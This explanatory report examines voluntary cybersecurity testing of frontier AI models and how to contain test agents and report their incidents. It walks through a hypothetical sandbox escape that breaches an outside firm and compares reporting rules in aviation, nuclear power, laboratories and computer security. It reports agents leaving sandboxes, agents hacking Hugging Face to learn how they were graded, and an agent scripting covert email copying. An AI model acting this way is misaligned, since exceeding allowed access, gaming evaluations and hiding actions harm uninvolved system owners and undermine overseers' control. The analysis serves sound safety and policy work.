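# Voluntary cybersecurity testing of frontier AI models, and the missing standards for containing and disclosing incidents

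## What a cyber test of an AI model involves and what can go wrong

A cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model finds and exploits weaknesses in computer systems. Developers run these tests on their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models), usually before release. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and outside firms that developers hire also run them. The results help a developer judge how useful a model would be to a criminal and which protections it needs before public release. Much of this testing is voluntary. In 2026, several models under test broke into real systems that were not part of the test, and how to run these tests safely and whom to tell when one goes wrong became a separate topic of discussion.

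On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI) in the official language of federal agencies. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same technologies, and agencies need not rewrite older documents. The order puts no duties on private companies, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The US centre that tests frontier models, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also changed its name from CAISI to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. An October document about "SI agents" therefore concerns the same kind of system as an August document about AI agents.

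### From the task to the score

In a hypothetical case, a developer, Alder, has finished training a model and hires an evaluator, Birch, to find out how well it can hack. Birch rents machines from a cloud provider, Cedar.

Birch begins by choosing a task. The simplest is a capture-the-flag exercise, a format human hackers have long used for competitions and practice. A deliberately flawed machine holds a short string of characters, the flag, which nobody should be able to read without exploiting the flaw. The agent solves the task by submitting the correct string. A simulated network is more demanding. Birch might build a fictional company with twenty machines, staff accounts and a finance server, start the agent on an ordinary employee's computer, and ask for one file from the finance server. To get it, the agent has to map the network, steal a password, move to another machine, gain an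 administrator's rights there, and so on. A model that solves single puzzles may still fail over thirty such steps, so evaluators also use simulated networks, even though they are more expensive.

The model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called a harness or scaffold, makes it an agent. The harness gives the model the task, and the model generates a command, such as a network scan. The harness runs the command and returns the output to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times, until the agent submits an answer or reaches its limit on time or computation. The tools and limits can change the score considerably, so a result reflects the performance of the model and the harness together.

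The test runs in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from outside systems. Containment is a broader term for all the technical and organisational measures that keep the agent's actions inside the intended test, from the separation between virtual machines to a named person with the authority to stop a run. In October 2026, three American agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA) jointly published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. Their advice includes giving an agent only the access its task needs, using machines once and then discarding them where possible, and limiting communication between agents to intended channels. They also advise builders to assume that agents will often find and exploit any misconfiguration.

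Cutting the sandbox off from every network is the simplest option, and it works for many capture-the-flag tasks but not for others. The model usually runs on the developer's own servers, so Birch's harness has to reach Alder over a network even if the target machines can't reach anything. Agents may also need to install tools from public software libraries or look up the documentation for a program they are attacking. For such cases, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a strict allowlist where possible, which limits the agent to listed addresses, with a monitored gateway for the remaining traffic. A common compromise is a mirror, a local copy of a software library that stands between the sandbox and the internet. But the mirror is also a computer with flaws, and an agent whose task is to find flaws might find those too.

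An agent can get out of a sandbox by exploiting a weakness in its isolation or by using a route that somebody left open by mistake. A manager at the security firm Forescout draws this distinction in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, and adds that instructions cannot make up for weak infrastructure in either case. A sentence in the prompt about an "offline simulation" does not block network traffic. Clear written instructions on the limits of the task are still worth having, and the three agencies recommend them, but only alongside technical limits.

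Alder's public model will refuse most requests to attack a server, partly because of its training and partly because separate filters screen its inputs and outputs. Birch will often ask for a version without these safeguards, because a low score with them on could mean either that the model couldn't do the task or that it could but refused. Attackers sometimes manage to talk models out of their refusals, so the evaluator wants to know what the model can do without safeguards. A separate round with the safeguards on can then measure how well they work. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA's description of the October guidance as aimed particularly at "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards".

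Removing a model's refusals for a test also removes a safeguard that might have stopped it from attacking a machine outside the test. It is hard to say how much protection is lost, because refusing to hack and keeping to the agreed target are different behaviours. A developer could in principle train away the first and keep the second, but it would be unwise to design a sandbox that relies on this.

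Monitoring means watching the agent as it works and keeping records for later review. The October guidance, as lawyers summarise it in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, covers the model's reasoning and output, the harness, the host machines and the network. Testers can also plant canaries, such as a fake password that no legitimate attempt at the task would use, so that any use of it sets off an alarm. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security firm Mitiga objects that the guidance's list leaves out identity, meaning the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts on other people's services. Mitiga has a commercial interest as a security vendor, but the objection seems right, because a stolen token works from any machine and people who watch only the sandbox can lose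 sight of how a person or agent uses it elsewhere. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop had raised a related worry that isolating a single machine may not stop an agent with access to several connected services.

Monitoring is part of containment if an alarm goes off within seconds and stops the run, but a log that somebody reads three weeks later helps only the investigation. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind the models' abilities. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, assumes in its incident response guidance that incidents are inevitable, and therefore puts more weight on detection.

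Scoring a capture-the-flag task is easy because the string either matches or doesn't. Birch would normally run each task several times and report the share of successes; on a simulated network, it might count how many steps the agent completed. Somebody then has to read at least a sample of the records, because an agent can get the flag by a route the designers never intended, such as finding the file where the scoring program keeps the answers. That kind of shortcut can also lead out of the sandbox. Kapoor and Narayanan's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them.

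### Who is responsible for what

Four parties have a stake in Birch's test. Alder supplies the model and decides which safeguards to remove. Birch writes the task and instructions, builds the sandbox and sets the network rules. Cedar owns the machines and may notice odd traffic leaving them, but it has little idea what any given customer is running. The fourth party is the owner of any system the agent reaches by mistake. In this example, that is Dogwood, a small firm that sells booking software. Dogwood doesn't know about the test, hasn't agreed to it and has no contract about it with any of the others.

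Trouble is most likely between Alder and Birch, because each can assume that the other has checked whether the test machines can reach the internet. The Mitiga executive in TechRadar describes a real case in which a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an evaluation partner left test machines on the live internet. A contract can specify beforehand who tests the isolation, who may stop a run, and who calls the owner of a system that an agent has entered, and how soon. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in the NIST workshop wanted contract terms covering incident notification and vendors' duties, as well as clear responsibilities across vendors and other partners.

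Dogwood is in the weakest position. The same Mitiga executive complains that owners like Dogwood fall outside the October guidance, whose main audience is organisations that train or evaluate agents. The complaint is fair about the audience but less fair about the contents, because the guidance does include telling the owners of compromised systems, even if the agent only passed through them. It also recommends a channel for outside reports, which may be more useful than it looks because Dogwood could easily be the first to notice something. Its staff would see a strange login from one of Cedar's addresses, assume it was an ordinary criminal, and have no reason to think of Alder or Birch.

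### Three things with the name "voluntary framework"

"Voluntary framework" can refer to a government's testing offer, to guidance on handling incidents, or to a company's own policy. They do different jobs.

Under a testing offer, a developer lets a government's specialists measure how well a model can hack, usually before its release. The terms cover matters such as who gets access, for how long, and who sees the results. Because the purpose is to learn what the model can do, an offer can be complete without mentioning containment. Incident guidance treats the test itself as a possible source of harm, and covers how to build the sandbox, when to shut a run down, and whom to tell. The October practices and Japan AISI's document are both guidance of this type, not methods for measuring how dangerous a model is. A company policy is a developer's own account of which abilities it tests for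 and what protections it will apply if it finds them, and the developer can revise it.

So if Alder announces that it "follows the voluntary framework", it may have promised a lot about its sandboxes or nothing at all. The mix-up is easier to make because the institutions overlap. CAISSI tests frontier models and, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, drew on that experience to help write the incident guidance.

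Each of the three may have legal effect even though it is voluntary. Six technology companies signed commitments on model controls and audits at the White House on 29 September, and Arnold & Porter write that such promises can, over time, shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. Lawyers writing in National Law Review expect the October practices to become a benchmark in the same way. These are lawyers' predictions, and a court could disagree.

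### A near miss, a breach and four deadlines

Birch starts its test in March. It has given its fictional company a name that happens to be Dogwood's real web address. It lets the agents fetch tools through a mirror, but a configuration error allows the mirror to forward requests to any address on the internet.

On 3 March, one agent finds that the mirror forwards requests. It writes the route into its notes, then runs out of time. Nothing has left the sandbox. This is a near miss, an event that did not become an incident but could foreseeably have done so. Anyone who read the log that day could close the route, but nobody reads the log.

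On 10 March another agent uses the same route, reaches Dogwood's real server, guesses an administrator's password and copies a list of customers. That is a test breach, an event in which a model under training or evaluation acts on systems or people outside the intended test. On 24 March a Birch engineer, puzzled by an odd score, finds outside addresses in the network log. Birch tells Alder on 27 March, and on 2 April the two firms confirm that the server was Dogwood's.

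Suppose a rule gives them 72 hours to report. A reporting clock has a time limit and an event that starts the count, and the starting event matters more than the limit.

| Event that starts the clock | Date | End of the 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence: the agent enters Dogwood's server | 10 March | 13 March |
| Discovery by the evaluator, Birch | 24 March | 27 March |
| Discovery by the developer, Alder | 27 March | 30 March |
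| Confirmation that the server was Dogwood's | 2 April | 5 April |

The 72-hour deadline can move by as much as 23 days, depending on what starts the clock. If the clock starts when the breach occurs, the deadline passes eleven days before anybody knows there is something to report, so a firm can be penalized for bad luck as well as poor monitoring. If it starts at confirmation, Alder can delay the deadline by investigating slowly. Discovery seems the most sensible starting point, though it gives a firm some reason not to look very hard and leaves open whose discovery counts. If Birch's knowledge counts as Alder's, the deadline falls on the day Alder first hears of the breach.

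A rule also has to define which events it covers, and the example is hard to classify. The October guidance uses the term "SI control incident" for significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Birch had told the agent to break into a company called Dogwood, and National Law Review reads the definition as depending on whether the agent departed from its mandate, so the attack may count as instructed. But NIST, NSA and CISA count implicit limits on the task as well as explicit ones, and their examples of a control incident include exploiting a misconfiguration that a person introduced by mistake. The attack seems better classed as uninstructed, since the agent reached Dogwood through a mirror that was there for fetching tools. If a hostile web page had instead planted the order to attack Dogwood in text that the agent read,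 the agencies would treat the action as instructed and the definition would not cover it, even though Dogwood would have lost the same customer list.

The near miss of 3 March deserves more attention than it would probably get. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long argued for collecting such events, because serious incidents yield too little data for firm conclusions as they become rarer, while trends in minor events and near misses show which safety barriers are weak. Deciding what counts as a near miss takes judgement. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. "Near miss" seems the natural label because no email was copied, though a strict reader could count writing the scripts as a small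 incident.

### Whom to tell

Notification means telling an affected party or an authority about an incident, while disclosure means making it public. Alder and Birch have four audiences to consider, whose needs differ.

To act that day, Dogwood needs to know which account the agent used, what the agent copied, and when. The October guidance includes sharing timelines and transcripts with the victim's incident responders. The authorities may include the police and whichever regulator deals with stolen customer data, and any legal duties to report come first. CAISSI and the National Security Agency would also like voluntary reports of the case, and they are more interested in what the agent did without permission, and why, than in the damage to a server. Other developers want to know about the mirror, since they may have made the same mistake with the same software, but they don't need Dogwood's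 name. The public needs enough information to judge whether Alder and Birch have their tests under control.

These wishes conflict over timing. If Alder publishes before Dogwood has changed its passwords, criminals learn whom to attack. If it waits until every detail is certain, other laboratories keep running the same faulty mirror. Alder could avoid most of the conflict by telling Dogwood and the authorities on 2 April, other developers a day later without naming Dogwood, and the public once Dogwood is safe. For public disclosure, the October guidance, as The Vanguard USA summarises it, recommends sharing details "as early as feasible", where appropriate. That phrase gives no number of days and no starting event, so Alder could publish on 5 April or in June and claim either way to have followed it.

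## How aviation, nuclear power, laboratories and computer security report incidents

Aviation, nuclear power, biological research and computer security all have rules on who must report an incident, to whom and how soon, but these rules differ. An American pilot can report a mistake to an agency with no power to punish pilots, while a nuclear operator has to telephone the same regulator that can fine it. Most of these arrangements followed a particular accident or attack. In both aviation and nuclear power, someone had earlier survived nearly the same accident, but the people who needed to know had not heard about it.

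### Aviation

An aircraft can crash far from the country that built it, so governments agreed on common rules for investigating accidents. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, first adopted these rules, Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, in 1951. The country where the accident happens opens the investigation. As soon as possible, it must notify the country that registered the aircraft and the countries of its operator, designer and manufacturer, and each of these may send a representative. For larger aircraft, the investigators must issue a preliminary report within 30 days, and they should publish the final report within twelve months if they can. Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents. Courts may still use separate proceedings to pursue whoever was at fault, but the annex restricts their use of cockpit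 recordings and witness statements.

In the United States, the duty to report falls on the aircraft's operator, meaning whoever causes or authorises the flight, such as the owner or lessee. The federal rules in *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*, published in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), require the operator to notify the nearest office of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) "immediately, and by the most expeditious means available". The operator reports what it knows at that point, such as the aircraft's position, the number of dead and injured, and any dangerous cargo. It must then file a written report within ten days of an accident, or after seven days if an overdue aircraft is still missing.

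An accident, for this purpose, involves death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft between the time anyone boards intending to fly and the time everyone has left. An injury is serious if, for example, it requires more than 48 hours in hospital, while dents in the aircraft's skin or the failure of a single engine don't count as substantial damage. An incident is any other occurrence that affects or could affect the safety of operations. Because that definition is so broad, operators must give immediate notice of an incident only if it is on a list of serious ones, and must file a written report on it only if the Board asks.

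Several entries on the list are near misses. An airline must notify the NTSB if its aircraft lands on a taxiway, or if its crew has to act immediately to avoid another aircraft on the runway. An operator must also notify the NTSB if a pilot flying on instruments had to obey a collision-avoidance alarm to avert a substantial risk of hitting another aircraft. NTSB's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (2010) added to the reportable incidents. A list will always leave out some near misses, and the collision-alarm entry still requires judgement. But an airline whose aircraft lands on a taxiway knows it must report the incident without having to judge how close it came to an accident.

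The operator must also preserve the wreckage and the flight and voice recordings until the Board takes custody of them or releases them. It may move wreckage only for reasons such as rescuing people or protecting the public. It must keep its internal documents about the event until the Board authorises otherwise. Without these duties, prompt reporting would be much less useful, because an operator could report an accident and then erase the recordings.

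The NTSB then investigates. It is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces the safety rules. The NTSB can't fine anyone and can only recommend changes, sometimes to the FAA itself. Federal law keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives airlines and manufacturers somewhat less reason to fight over the wording.

#### Reports that go to NASA

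These duties don't cover a pilot who misreads a chart, descends too early and still lands safely. On 1 December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an approach clearance and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake six weeks earlier and survived. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots didn't get the warning. *NASA ASRS Reports*, from the pilots' association AOPA, traces the voluntary reporting programme to the investigation of a 1974 airline crash, which revealed how little information the parties were sharing.

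The FAA started the programme in April 1975, but it was asking pilots to describe their violations to the agency that could suspend their licences. In August 1975 it agreed that NASA, which has no enforcement role in aviation, would receive and analyse the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) followed in 1976. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), this arrangement kept reporters anonymous to the FAA so that more would come forward. Anyone may report, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, and they can report hazards as well as things that went wrong.

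Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA staff screen the report and can contact the reporter if something is unclear. They then stamp the strip with the date and return it without keeping a copy, so only the reporter has proof of filing. They also delete whatever could identify the reporter or anyone else in the report. If a hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA after removing the names. According to the FAA, nobody had breached this confidentiality under NASA's management up to 2021.

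The protection from punishment has limits. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using an ASRS report in an enforcement case, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. But the FAA may learn of the same mistake from a controller, and then it can open a case without the report. It may find that the pilot broke the rules, but as a matter of policy it won't impose a civil penalty or suspend the pilot's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

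- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and didn't reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days.

The ten days run from the violation, or from the date when the person "became aware or should have been aware" of it, so a pilot can't extend the deadline by avoiding finding out. NASA's shorter version of the condition is ten days from the event, and a cautious pilot would meet that deadline.

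Reports about accidents and crimes get none of this protection. NASA forwards accident reports to the NTSB and the FAA, and criminal matters to the Justice Department and the FAA, with the reporter's name attached. So a pilot who mistakes an accident for an incident could end up sending the FAA a report that names them and admits a violation. The waiver of penalties also has a weaker legal basis than the ban on using reports, because it rests on an FAA circular that by its own terms is not binding.

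The promise of immunity was originally broader. FAA officials came to believe that they couldn't enforce the rules properly under it, and the agency's administrator, Langhorne Bond, proposed to narrow it. The aviation community objected so strongly that he modified the proposal. Pilots have less reason to be careful if filing a report cancels any penalty, but they won't file one if they expect to be punished. The exclusions for deliberate violations and repeat offenders seem a reasonable compromise, though it is hard to know how many reports they deter.

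ASRS reports can show that a hazard exists, but they are a poor measure of how common it is. AOPA notes that pilots often file to obtain the waiver, so the reports probably lean towards mistakes that somebody else might have noticed. Fewer than 20 per cent of ASRS reports enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. Airlines and other certificate holders also run their own programmes with the FAA, usually with a union as well. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* records 767 of these programmes at 262 operators.

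### Nuclear power

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the signs and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the same type of valve had stuck open and the operators had made a similar mistake. That reactor was running at low power and was not seriously damaged. The manufacturer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) knew about the event, but the operators at Three Mile Island had received no clear warning.

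The NRC's present rules, issued in 1983 and amended many times since, require a plant's licence holder to notify the agency by telephone and submit written reports. The deadlines below come from eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* for telephone notifications and eCFR's *Licensee event report system* for written reports.

| Deadline | Event that starts the clock | Examples of what the operator reports |
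|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Declaration of an emergency | Any of the emergency classes in the plant's emergency plan |
| 1 hour | Occurrence | An authorised departure from the plant's technical specifications |
| 4 hours | Occurrence | A shutdown that the specifications require; an unplanned emergency shutdown of a running reactor |
| 8 hours | Occurrence | Serious degradation of a main safety barrier; transport of a contaminated person to an outside hospital |
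| 60 days | Discovery | A written report on many of the same events, and on some that need no call |

A deadline of one hour after the event is realistic for a reactor, where trained people watch the instruments day and night, but it would make little sense for a fault that lay hidden for months. The NRC deals with hidden faults partly through the wording of its eight-hour rule, which requires the operator to telephone about a condition that "at the time of discovery could have prevented" a vital safety system from working. If engineers find in June that a pump would have failed in January, but it has since been repaired, this provision doesn't require a call. The rule for written reports omits "at the time of discovery", so it covers the January fault as well. For most events, both requirements go back three years.

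Nuclear operators must report near misses by law. They have to report a problem that could have made a safety system fail when the plant needed it, even if no system failed and nothing leaked. The NRC doesn't require a report in this category if a single component fails while a spare in the same system could have done its job.

The operator also doesn't have to make the notification when a safety system starts up during a test as part of a pre-planned sequence. If the system starts during the test for some other reason, the operator still has to report it.

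An operator must also call the NRC within four hours if an event touches on public health, staff safety or the environment and the operator plans a news release or has told, or will tell, another government agency. After any first call, the operator must keep the NRC up to date, including on plant behaviour it doesn't understand, so it can make a useful early report without knowing the cause.

In the written report, the operator must describe the event clearly enough for someone who knows nuclear plants in general, but not this one, to understand it. The report must give the dates and times, the cause of each failure or human error if known, how the staff discovered it, any similar events at the same plant, and what the operator will do to prevent another. It must also assess what else could have performed the failed equipment's function. These details make the report useful to engineers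 at other plants, who may use the same equipment. The NRC's newer licensing rules, Part 53, also set a 60-day deadline, according to the eCFR.

#### How much is worth reporting

The nuclear industry has long complained that it reports too much. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) cut reports on events of little or no safety significance. In August 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to drop all immediate notifications of nonemergency events. Industry commenters argued that they didn't need these notifications. According to the Federal Register's *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021), several of them relied mainly on the written reports, the NRC's inspection reports and general notices, and an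 industry-run database.

The notification calls also serve the regulator and the public, separately from what plants learn from one another. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff warned that dropping some of the calls could leave the agency less aware of what happens at plants, weaken its oversight and make events less visible to outsiders. They also thought safety might improve if operators concentrated on the more serious events. In a later paper, the staff proposed dropping only the notifications that were unimportant to safety, needed no prompt action or duplicated another process.

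The question was still open in September 2026. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists new requirements for reporting nonemergency events among the changes in a broad NRC proposal, which also aims to reduce routine reporting and recordkeeping. It seems fairly clear that some of the old calls wasted time. But the NRC could find that out only because it had decades of reports to review, which a field with no reports does not have.

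#### Severity, investigation and self-regulation

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990, helps officials explain an event to the public. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Three Mile Island is rated 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima are rated 7. Officials consider the effect on people and the environment, the state of the barriers inside the plant, and how much of the layered protection failed. Under the last criterion, a near miss can be rated even if no radiation escaped. Early ratings can be badly wrong. Japan's regulator first rated Fukushima 4 and took a month to raise it to 7.

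The plant usually investigates its own event first and writes the report, and NRC inspectors, some of whom work at the plant full time, check its account. The NRC can send a special team after a serious event. It both investigates events and enforces the rules, whereas aviation separates those roles. The law protects employees who raise safety concerns from retaliation, and the NRC may reduce a penalty for a company that finds and corrects its own violation. However, a plant can't send a required report to a neutral third party in exchange for a waiver.

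The industry also polices itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Utilities founded it in December 1979, after a presidential commission on Three Mile Island urged the industry to set and enforce its own standards of excellence. Every operator of a commercial nuclear plant in the United States is a member. Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other utilities spends a couple of weeks at each plant, watches people work and gives the plant a rating. INPO also collects reports of events and near misses and shares the lessons with its members. Industry commenters told the NRC that they relied on INPO's database.

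INPO puts pressure on its members partly through embarrassment, because chief executives hear how their plants compare with those of their peers. The industry's mutual insurer has also taken INPO's ratings into account when setting premiums. INPO keeps the ratings confidential, which makes frank criticism easier but public scrutiny harder.

Several features of the industry helped. The companies mostly didn't compete for the same customers, so they lost little by telling each other about a faulty pump. They also knew that another meltdown anywhere in the country could close all their plants. And a company that ignored INPO still had to answer to the NRC, the regulator, which could shut down its reactors. An industry body without that regulatory support would be much weaker. Even with it, the system has missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through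 the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC's inspectors had caught the damage in the preceding years.

### Biological laboratories

Laboratories that study dangerous microbes keep them behind barriers, and their reporting rules apply when the microbes escape. Of the four fields, laboratories are the closest parallel to a model that leaves its sandbox.

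The strictest American rules cover "select agents", a government list of pathogens and toxins that includes the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. Congress first regulated their transfer in 1996, after a man in Ohio obtained plague bacteria by mail order. It extended the controls to possession and use in 2002, after the anthrax letters of autumn 2001. Under the select-agent regulations (42 CFR 73.19 for human pathogens), a laboratory that discovers a release must immediately notify either the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Agriculture Department's inspection service, APHIS. It must also submit a written form within seven days. The first notice includes the agent, the place and time of the release, the number of people who may have been exposed and what the laboratory has done in response.

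A laboratory must report a release when it exposes a worker or when the agent gets past the primary barriers, such as the sealed cabinet where the work takes place. The agent doesn't have to leave the building. If a flask breaks on the floor outside the cabinet, the laboratory must report it even if everyone wore protection and nobody fell ill. The rules therefore cover many events that an outsider would call near misses because the outer walls and air filters still held. The laboratory doesn't have to report a spill that stays inside the cabinet and reaches nobody, or a weakness that somebody notices before anything escapes. It must also report any lost or stolen sample, even one it later recovers.

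Incidents must be reported immediately after discovery, but two well-known cases show that this rule can achieve little when the people who discover a problem keep quiet. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, from a select agent. The university reported the infection more than a year later, after a watchdog group began requesting its records. The CDC suspended the university's select-agent research, and the university eventually paid a $1 million penalty. In 2014 a CDC laboratory accidentally contaminated a mild flu sample with dangerous H5N1 bird flu and sent it to an Agriculture Department laboratory. The recipients told the CDC's flu laboratory in May, but the CDC's leadership didn't hear about it until July, roughly six weeks later.

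A second set of duties comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary pause in some genetic engineering experiments, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to discuss how to resume them safely. The NIH Guidelines followed in 1976. Under the April 2024 edition, an institution must report significant problems, violations, and research-related accidents and illnesses involving engineered genetic material within 30 days. A spill must be reported immediately if it causes an overt exposure at the second of the four biosafety levels, or even a potential exposure at the third. The reports go to the institution's biosafety committee and to NIH.

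An institution that takes NIH funding for this type of research must apply the Guidelines to all such work on its premises, whoever pays for the project, and can lose that funding if it doesn't. A private company that takes no NIH money may follow them voluntarily.

Neither set of rules gives people who report incidents anything like the waiver of penalties that pilots can get. Workers at select-agent laboratories can report concerns anonymously to an inspector general's hotline, but this does not protect their employer. The laboratory usually investigates itself, and the agencies that receive select-agent reports also inspect the laboratories and can suspend their registration. The CDC also runs select-agent laboratories, so it can be both the regulator and the organisation responsible for a spill. Texas A&M probably deserved its penalty, but other universities also learned from it that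 an honest report might lead to a penalty. A confidential channel like ASRS seems appropriate here.

### Computer security

In aviation, nuclear power and laboratory work, the organisation that runs the hazardous activity has to report incidents. An airline reports on its aircraft, a utility on its reactor and a laboratory on its pathogens. Computer security rules mostly put the duty on the organisation that was attacked. This made sense when the attackers were criminals or foreign spies, who wouldn't report themselves. NIST likewise wrote its general guide to incident response, SP 800-61r3, mainly for organisations defending their own systems. If an AI agent under test broke into a hospital, computer security rules could require the hospital to report it but not the company that ran the test.

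The newest American law of this type is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Congress passed it in March 2022, after Russian spies broke into federal agencies through software from the firm SolarWinds and criminals caused the 2021 shutdown of the Colonial fuel pipeline. The government knew about the SolarWinds intrusion partly because a security firm that was also a victim chose to announce it. CIRCIA would require operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and power companies, to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. They would have to report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

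The duty starts only when a final rule from CISA takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and moved its target to May 2026. In return, the Act protects the organisation that reports. Regulators may not take enforcement action against the victim based on a report alone, nobody can sue over the act of reporting, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. The ASRS waiver instead covers the individual who made the mistake.

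Listed companies must report some cyber incidents to investors. A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in July 2023 requires public disclosure within four business days of the company deciding that an incident is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The deadline therefore depends on the company's own judgement. The company must decide without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident, but what counts as unreasonable is open to dispute. The US attorney general can postpone disclosure if it would put national security or public safety at serious risk. A large company could suffer an intrusion of great technical interest and not have to file a report, because the intrusion wouldn't affect its share price.

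The European Union has tried to get reports that are both fast and accurate by requiring them in stages. Its NIS2 directive, which member states had to write into national law by October 2024, covers medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital services. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, an organisation must send an early warning to the national authority or its incident response team. A fuller notification, with a first assessment, is due within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report on the cause and remedies within a month of that notification. The organisation may also have to tell its customers without undue delay. NIS2 defines near misses but leaves reporting them voluntary, and the mere act of notifying doesn't increase an organisation's liability.

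After reporting an incident, the victim normally investigates with a hired security firm, while the police look for the attacker. In 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security set up a body closer to the NTSB, the Cyber Safety Review Board, to study major incidents. The board could not compel evidence, but its 2024 report strongly criticized Microsoft, whose weak security had let Chinese hackers read American officials' email. In January 2025 the department dismissed the board's members while they were studying Chinese intrusions into telephone companies. The NTSB has stronger legal protection because Congress created it by statute.

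Computer security has no confidential reporting system as large as ASRS, though a NASA presentation (2021) discussed applying the aviation model elsewhere. Its most developed way of handling near misses is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which often begins before anyone has exploited the flaw. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately. After the maker has had time to write a fix, the researcher or a coordinating body publishes the details so that users know to install the fix. If the maker doesn't respond, or several products share the flaw, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can step in. The US government funded that centre in 1988, after a student's self-copying program disabled thousands of computers.

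The time limits are customs, and they work because the researcher has the information and can publish it. CERT normally publishes 45 days after it first tries to contact the maker, whether or not a fix exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. A maker therefore knows that its customers will learn of the flaw even if it stalls, and that acting quickly gives it a head start on criminals. Researchers take a legal risk because testing someone else's system can break computer crime law. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue them.

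## Voluntary testing and incident proposals from 2023 to May 2026

In 2023 AI developers began promising governments that they would test their models for hacking ability. Those promises were mostly about what users might do with a model. Proposals for AI incident reporting over the next three years tended to start from the same concern, and few covered agents that do damage during testing.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

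On 21 July 2023 seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted eight voluntary commitments at the White House. The first was to red-team every major release of a model more powerful than those already on the market, which means having insiders and outsiders attack the model to find weaknesses. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the dangers to look for, including help with finding and exploiting software flaws, the effects of giving a model tools, and a model's capacity to copy itself. The companies had therefore agreed to test for several abilities an agent might use to leave a sandbox.

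The commitments don't cover how to isolate a model during these tests or whether to tell anyone if it gets out. The companies did promise to keep unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in a secure environment. That protects against theft, but an agent can attack Dogwood's server without its weights leaving that environment. The companies also promised to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, but set no deadline. They promised to publish a report, including safety evaluations, on each significant new model they released. If Alder had decided in April not to release its model, it would not have had to publish a report and could have kept the breach private without breaking a commitment.

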